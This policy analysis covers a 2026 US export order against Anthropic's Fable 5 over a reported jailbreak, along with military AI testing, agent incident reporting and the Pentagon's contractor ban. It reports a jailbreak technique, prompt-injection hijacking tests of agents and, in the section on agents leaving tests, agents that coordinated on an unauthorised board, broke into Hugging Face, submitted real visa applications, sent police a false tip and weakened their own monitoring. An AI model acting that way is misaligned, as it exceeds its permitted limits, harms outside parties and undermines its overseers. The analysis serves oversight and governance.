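Officials explained the order mostly through interviews and posts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account, given by David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and one official accused Anthropic of "recklessness".

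A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the technique, a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day.

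Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model tested could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous themselves, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could do against a harder target, because a weak model may match Fable 5 on an easy flaw and fail on a difficult one. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. Its case is better documented, but it had a strong reason to play the problem down because it had confidentially filed to go public just weeks earlier.

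Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI believed that about the old safeguards, the order is hard to justify. But this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI does not seem to have published its results.

Much of the other evidence also appears to be unpublished, including Amazon's report, any government evaluation from before the order, and the annex of approved organisations. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria he would use to lift the order. They asked for an answer by 26 June, but none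 seems to be public.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's count, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The government wanted more than a repair. In his second letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. The full terms are not public, but Anthropic published its own list of commitments:

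- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic had already done some of what it promised. Early access was supposed to be voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the first letter, but Anthropic made these promises while its two best models were under an export order. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal",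 according to S&P Global (2026).

### Two legal bases, each with a gap

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Commerce exercises both through Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Several agencies must first identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, through a process that includes public notice and comment. The Commerce Department then controls those technologies and may use interim measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

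The statute therefore allows a letter to one company, but only about a technology that the agencies have already identified. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so it almost certainly had not been through the public comment period that identification requires. The agencies might have identified a broader category that includes it, but no such finding seems to be public. The more natural reading of the statute is that Commerce may act before it writes regulations, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. The government could argue in response that interim controls are useless if Commerce has to wait for public comments.

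The second power is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets BIS require a licence by individual notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence services. No one has to identify the technology beforehand, but the section applies only to certain countries. A 2024 copy from BIS lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups of embargoed countries. Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

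The best argument for the wider order is that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Germany. Bans on many other products can be evaded the same way, though, and Commerce has usually responded by naming suspect buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that is-informed letters have often restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties, mainly in China.

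Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Lutnick's letter had no interagency review and did not require one, because such letters "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as licences, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. He may well be right about section 744.22(b). But section 4817 requires a separate interagency process to identify the technology, and S&P Global's account of his testimony doesn't mention it. If that process never took place, the first legal basis fails.

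### Is a model "technology"?

Both powers apply only to things that export law controls. In this law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as a weapon or a chip. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce would be treating a model itself as controlled technology for the first time, and Lutnick did not identify the other item that Fable 5 was needed for.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the easiest part of it to control. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration wrote an export rule for weights, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would not have solved this problem, because users never receive Fable 5's weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom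 might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have a better theory if it treated the model's output as the controlled technology. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build a cyberattack tool that export law already covers, the answer could be controlled information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any outputs. The theory would also support a much narrower order, since most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with cyberattacks.

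American sanctions law largely protects "informational materials", such as books and films. *Harvard Law Review* treats the export regulations as lacking this protection. But § 4817 bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power against material that the sanctions statute exempts, so the protection may well restrict the first of Lutnick's two powers. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question.

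### Is an answer an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer travels. Commerce had told companies for years that providing a service in this way is generally not an export:

- In BIS (2009), the bureau advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations.
- In 2011 it added that a foreign employee who maintains cloud servers does not thereby receive an export of the customers' data.
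- In BIS (2014), it considered customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it, and confirmed its earlier view.

Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026 and that companies had widely relied on them. Commerce can reinterpret its own rules, but it doesn't seem to have explained how the Anthropic letter fits with these opinions.

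The 2011 opinion gives the government some support. Under it, a foreigner's access to controlled technology other than the customers' own data could still require a licence, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. An answer containing working attack code might count as such technology. A cloud customer in 2009 rented computing power and supplied the program and data, whereas Fable 5 supplies the substance of the answer.

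Commerce can apply export controls to a foreigner's use of a model inside the United States only if that use involves a "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. *Harvard Law Review* doubts that a conversation with a model releases either, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the risk of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the risk of distillation is a poor reason to treat every answer as one.

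In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill suggests that Commerce doesn't already have this power, but it is weak evidence, because courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law and members may have wanted only to remove doubt. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence against Commerce because it wrote them.

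### The customer who sued

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its platform around Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction.

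Commerce lifted the order a week later. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* does not seem to have produced a ruling, and it is unclear how the case ended. Courts generally will not decide whether an order was lawful once it is no longer in force. They make an exception if the government could easily do the same thing again, and Kessler's remark about tools would have helped Legion argue that it could.

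### Was an export order a good way to do this?

The order took both models offline within hours, whereas writing a regulation takes months. Lifting the order was slower, partly because nobody had agreed on how to judge whether a jailbreak was serious or had been fixed. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find.

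The order was much less precise. The reported failure concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. An export control also does not prevent Americans from misusing a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied while keeping Fable 5 available to every American, with the jailbreak still working. The order worked as a safety recall only because Anthropic could not comply with it more narrowly.

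Lutnick disclosed no evidence in the letter, so people outside the government had to guess at his motives. Hegseth made this worse by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The quick reversal is some evidence against a vendetta, and so is the White House's decision that same month to ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. But the order to Anthropic, unlike that request, carried criminal penalties.

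Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only from the department that had just imposed the requirement. Companies can normally appeal a BIS decision to the under secretary, but that was Kessler, who would have had to overrule his own boss. Courts are also a weak check. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had.

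There is a good case for acting first and explaining later. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak was as bad as officials believed, each day of delay would let attackers find flaws that they could keep using after Anthropic fixed the model. A short suspension is harmful but reversible. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product, and Amazon was a credible source because, as a major investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose money from the warning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

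Security specialists objected that the order hurt defenders rather than attackers. In an open letter covered in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they accepted that the models could find vulnerabilities and write working exploits, but said other models could too. Attackers could switch to another model, while American companies lost the one they were using to find their own flaws. A researcher who had reviewed the findings called the order an "own goal", according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

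The urgency is a better reason for asking Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for a few days than for issuing this order. It does not explain why Mythos 5 had to be withdrawn too, or why that model's partners waited two weeks for an exemption. Anthropic already knew who the partners were, so Lutnick could have included a list like the 26 June one in his first letter.

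## How is a model judged fit for security work without technical standards?

Each organisation runs its own tests and sets its own pass mark, and most of the results stay private. The Fable 5 suspension in June lasted longer because officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to score a jailbreak. An analyst who wants a ranked target list has a similar problem, because there is no published limit on how often the list may be wrong.

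### Why ordinary weapons testing fits badly

Testers of a new missile know what it is supposed to do. They fire it in heat, in rain and under jamming, count the misses, and expect the factory to keep building the same missile. An older statute generally bars a major weapons programme from entering full production until the Pentagon's operational test office has reported on such trials.

Few of these assumptions hold for a frontier model. An analyst can use the same model to rank targets and to translate an intercepted call, and a good score on one task is weak evidence about the other. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a "test now, deploy forever" approach is obsolete for models that do many tasks and change constantly. A new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well.

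Testers also have to examine the application around the model and the person operating it. The application selects which field reports the model receives and which tools it can use. If it cuts off a long report just before the line identifying a building as a school, even an excellent model may rank that building as a target. Kane and Chaudhry warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, which is a particular danger when a model writes fluently and gives precise coordinates.

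Public benchmarks are not a substitute for technical standards. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that measures how often models make things up. Frontier models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When the questions were about things that do not exist, the rate reached 94 percent for some models. But the benchmark is older than the models now in use, and an analyst's application would normally supply the documents that the answer should come from. The error rate on the analyst's task could therefore be much lower, or it could be higher, since an enemy may have planted false information in those documents.

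The Pentagon could reasonably approve a model for one narrow task at a time, such as ranking vehicles in daytime drone footage. Ordinary testing methods would work fairly well for that. But the Pentagon would lose much of the benefit of a general-purpose model, and it would have to stop operators from using the model for anything else.

### Who tests, and under what authority?

| Tester | Basis for testing | Main question | Power to stop use |
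|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own safety rules and public promises | Is the model dangerous or easy to misuse? | Can withhold the model |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Does it create national security risks? | None |
| National Security Agency | Executive Order 14409 | Does it exceed the classified cyber threshold? | None under the order |
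| Pentagon offices | Weapons-testing law, internal policy and contracts | Does the system work for military users? | Can refuse to field it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Is it dangerous, and do its safeguards hold? | None |

Only the Pentagon's offices are responsible for determining whether a model is good enough for a military task. The other testers mostly look for dangers, such as whether a model could help a hacker, and a model that passes those tests can still make mistakes in military work, such as misreading a map.

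CAISI has the widest access of the American civilian testers. The May agreements also let it test models after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute.

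CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. One, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. In one test, evaluators tried to hijack AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task, by exposing them to malicious instructions during simulated work. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. The ratio helps someone choose between suppliers, but it does not show whether the better agent is secure enough. The developers have since replaced all the models in the comparison.

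Outsiders will probably learn even less from the NSA's tests, because federal access to models under the executive order comes with nondisclosure requirements, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, who took part in discussions of the order, expects the order to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Most updates would then get no NSA review, including those that change how well a model does an analyst's job.

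The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They depend on the Pentagon for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

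### The Pentagon's own testers

The Pentagon has been cutting its testing staff while buying more AI. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the operational test office to 46 people, about half its earlier size. The law requires that office to test major weapons programmes before full production, but a commercial model bought as a service would not usually count as one.

Congress has created one new duty by telling the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to form a team to assess AI models and to write a common assessment framework by June 2027. It is unclear how far the team has got. Trump made "assurance", which includes reliability, one of the four pillars of NSPM-11, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that he did not name an office to provide it or direct any money to it.

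The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at how Pentagon teams manage without firm rules. Its October report covers 10 officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

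Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The six teams that found risks may also be the more careful ones. The answers on monitoring are harder to excuse, because monitoring is the main way to catch a fault that testers missed. The division that helps teams apply the principles had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February and could offer only limited help. The Pentagon told the GAO it was unlikely to fill the rest.

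### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the Pentagon tests a model on 300 target-ranking tasks, and experts check every answer and find no serious errors. How often might the model still fail?

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that run even less likely, so the testers can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound.

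At 10,000 uses a day, a 1% error rate would mean 100 serious errors a day. The true number could be far lower, perhaps zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To bring the upper bound down to one error a day, the testers would need about 30,000 trials with no serious errors. If an expert takes five minutes to check each answer, that is 2,500 hours of work, or about a month's work for 16 people.

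The Pentagon could do this for one important task, even within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models, but not for everything its staff use AI for. In June, Michael put the number of monthly users at 1.5 million, up from about 80,000 six months earlier, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026).

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tenth of real tasks involve footage shot through smoke, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong. If the testers used only clear footage, the model could pass all 300 trials and still make about 200 serious errors a day. Running more trials on clear footage would make the testers more confident in an error rate that was too low. In a war, the enemy would also have reason to make more smoke, which would increase the errors.

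Updating the model causes a further problem, because the 300 successes came from the old version. Testers can reuse the tasks, but they must run them again and check the new answers. A developer who has seen the tasks might also have trained the new version on them, which would make a good score weaker evidence of its ability.

### Are current models reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic thinks current frontier models are not reliable enough to control weapons, and gave this as a reason for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The public evidence on this is mostly indirect. HalluLens, for example, measured factual recall. No public evaluation seems to show how often a current frontier model would choose the wrong target if it controlled a weapon.

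Kane and Chaudhry report that in the war with Iran, Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A 1% error rate would have put about ten wrong targets on that list. The Pentagon has not published how many suggestions were wrong or how many of those its staff caught, so the campaign shows that commanders found the system useful but provides little evidence of its accuracy. It provides even less evidence about autonomous weapons, where there may be nobody checking each target.

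A defender of the Pentagon can argue that Anthropic applies the wrong standard. Soldiers also misidentify targets, especially when tired or under fire, so the fair comparison is between a tested weapon and the people who would otherwise do the job. A weapon might also use a model for one limited function, with other software checking the result. General evidence that chatbots invent facts would then be a poor guide to how the weapon performs.

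This is a good argument for running the comparison, but it doesn't show what the result would be. A fair trial would fix the model version, define an error in advance, and give people and machines the same targets, including ones disguised by an opponent. It would also have to count refusals, since the appeals court in Washington treated unexpected refusals as a danger. A developer can make a model less likely to strike a school by making it more cautious, but the model will then also refuse more of the strikes that a commander legitimately needs.

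Until someone publishes a trial like this, Anthropic has the better case. It claims only that nobody has shown these models to be safe enough for this use, and the party that wants to deploy a weapon should have to provide the evidence. Anthropic's case would be weaker if it claimed that no system using a current model could ever pass. The Pentagon may have better evidence that is classified, but it apparently did not use any to answer Amodei when he raised reliability in the contract talks.

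### When agents leave the test

In 2026, some agents caused incidents outside the test environment while their developers were still evaluating them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

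*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

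These cases don't prove that the agents meant to cause harm. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. But the mistakes matter to a military buyer, because an agent that replaces a broken practice system with a live one without telling anyone could do the same during an exercise.

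The failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many test runs went as planned. The number of incidents is also uncertain. The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates the real total at over 80. About half of them reached an outside party, by his count. His company sells protection against such incidents, so the higher figure needs an independent check.

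### Who must be told, and by when?

The Delo commentary notes that no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the White House Accord sets no deadline for doing so. As a result, some victims learned of incidents long after they happened. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company discovered it 72 days later and told the police in early October. The TechRadar article also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach of the country's Medicare portal, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini.

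These delays have different causes. Anthropic could not warn the Philadelphia police about a tip it had not noticed, so a rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have saved only a few days. A duty to monitor test agents would have helped more. But a deadline could make a large difference if a developer has known about a breach for weeks.

Existing laws elsewhere did not close the gap. California has a reporting law for frontier developers, but officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators, which suggests that the reporting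 laws bring few incidents to public attention.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.) The visa applications seem to fit this definition even though nobody hacked the State Department. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists other examples, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders.

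The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This distinction helps engineers, who would fix the two problems differently, but it is less useful to the affected organisation, which needs a warning whether the agent acted by itself or an attacker misled it. A reporting duty should probably cover both cases and require the cause to be recorded separately.

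The practices are voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and to share information about control incidents and near-misses (events that could easily have become incidents) with CAISI and the NSA. They also ask companies to inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". The agencies do not seem to have set a limit in hours or days.

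### Michael's reporting protocols

After the visa applications became public, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. On 15 October it assigned Michael to design the reporting process, and two days later Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he also rejected the idea that a developer can blame its agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

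In November, Michael was still working on the protocols with the companies, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's. On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists several agreed dates for audits and internal controls but none for incident reporting. No protocol seems to have been published, so developers still have to decide what "immediately" means and whom to call.

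The Force has also become gentler with companies. At the November meeting, officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting. This fits awkwardly with Clayton's remark about responsibility, but there is a good reason for it. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed and what the engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects punishment has reason to write a vague report or delay reporting.

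Relief from federal agencies would solve only part of that problem, because an agency can decline to use its own enforcement powers but generally can't stop a victim or a state from suing. The relief could also reward carelessness if it covered the incident as well as the report. It would be better to protect only companies that report quickly and help the victims.

Making the reporting duty mandatory would be harder. Clayton's panel is supposed to recommend improvements under "existing authorities", according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The Pentagon could write the duty into its own contracts, but imposing it on every frontier developer would probably require an act of Congress.

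### Who can see the records?

Someone investigating an incident needs to know which version of the model was running, what input it received and what it did. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors should also see what data the developer used for training and how the model changed over time. He has a commercial interest in companies keeping more records, but he is right. An auditor who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether a fault came from the model, an update or the application around it.

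These records have no common standard yet. NIST plans to examine how companies should log and trace what AI systems do, and may update its general guidance on incidents to cover malfunctions as well as attacks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. To protect logs from the agents themselves, the TechRadar article recommends relying on records kept by the system that an agent contacts, because agents have weakened their own monitoring before.

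The accord's external auditors are due by 31 December, but the companies have until 31 January to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any standards to audit against. The published terms do not specify which records the auditors can demand, so a company could meet those terms while showing its auditor very little.

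On a classified network, the records are also split between the developer, which knows how it trained the model, and the government, which holds the logs of operators' requests and the model's answers. If the analyst's target list is wrong, an auditor hired by the developer would normally need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission to see the request that produced it. The Pentagon's investigators would have the request, but could need the developer's training records to explain the error.

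## What must contractors do when the terms above them are unsettled?

Since late March 2026, the legal position has more or less been that contractors must keep Anthropic's products out of their Pentagon work but may use Claude for anything else. Few contractors were told this so plainly. Hegseth had announced a much wider ban, Pentagon offices sent out forms with different requirements, and large contractors rewrote those forms before passing them to their suppliers.

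### Why AI terms are hard to pass on

A prime contractor holds the contract with the government and usually hires subcontractors for part of the work. It copies obligations from its own contract into the subcontracts, and the subcontractors do the same with their suppliers, a practice called flow-down. Flow-down works for a rule like encrypting stored files, which every company can follow without knowing what the final customer does.

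Limits on a model's use often come from its developer, but compliance depends on the final customer. The developer's usage policy passes through a cloud provider or an integrator to the military user, while the Pentagon's terms pass through the same integrator to its suppliers. Suppose an integrator accepts a developer's ban on autonomous weapons and then promises the Pentagon any lawful use of its software. If an officer lawfully connects the software to an autonomous drone, the integrator must either block the use, breaking its promise to the Pentagon, or allow it, breaking its promise to the developer. The Pentagon could add a clause giving its own terms priority, but that would not normally bind a developer that never signed the contract.

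An integrator can avoid the conflict by promising the Pentagon less or by sending the disputed tasks to a different model. Either way, it has to know beforehand which tasks will be disputed, and on a classified network it may not see them.

### Palantir and Maven

Palantir was in this position with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Palantir's contracts with Anthropic and the Pentagon do not seem to be public, so it is unclear how Palantir reconciled their terms.

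Claude did some of Maven's most sensitive work. Analysts organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, and Claude and other language models then processed the data for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline.

Palantir could not simply replace Claude in Maven, because the system used many prompts and workflows built around it, according to Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty*, which relays a Reuters report. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said only that its products would "probably" work with other models in future (Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026)). A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US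 Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Yet three days later, when Maven still used Claude, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was making Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military.

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", along with about 90% of classified work (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said in early October that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the last users were outside Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

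Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claimed that replacing Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir says models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia took over (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar and Michael both had an interest in making the switch sound easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play". Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake.

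### How far the exclusion reaches

Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* likens Hegseth's February ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic to the Huawei ban, which bars contractors from using certain telecoms equipment even in work unrelated to the government. Congress passed the Huawei ban as a statute, but no statute authorised Hegseth's.

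The formal designations covered much less. The § 3252 notice applied to purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the FASCSA designation covers more of the Pentagon's technology and applies to both prime contracts and subcontracts. It is still limited to work for the Pentagon.

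Companies had to choose which version to believe. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin would look to other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. The courts later supported Microsoft's reading.

| 2026 | What happened | What a contractor had to do |
|---|---|---|
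| 27 February | Hegseth's post | Read literally, end all business with Anthropic at once |
| Early March | Both designations and the Pentagon's removal memo | Stop using Anthropic products in Pentagon work within 180 days |
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the post and the § 3252 designation | Still remove them from Pentagon work, now under FASCSA alone |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation | No change |
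| 27 August | Lin strikes down the measures she had suspended | No change |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the FASCSA designation | No change, but less reason to wait |

The rulings changed the legal basis for the duty more than the duty itself. A contractor that read only the August headlines could have thought the ban was over. Within about a week, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right about Pentagon work, because the FASCSA designation was still in force.

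It is less clear how that designation binds a particular company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the exclusion reaches contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, and through contract changes, agency directives and requests for certification. The clause prohibits supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". But it was written for formal FASCSA orders, and Mondaq's *ICYMI* noted in the spring that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. If it still has not, a company whose contract does not name Anthropic could argue that the clause alone does not bar Anthropic's products. Few companies would want to make that argument to their main customer, and the Pentagon could defeat it by amending the contract.

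### Deadlines and certificates

The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then set a 180-day limit ending on 2 September. She restarted the count with a new memo on 2 April, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Lin had issued her injunction a week before the second memo.

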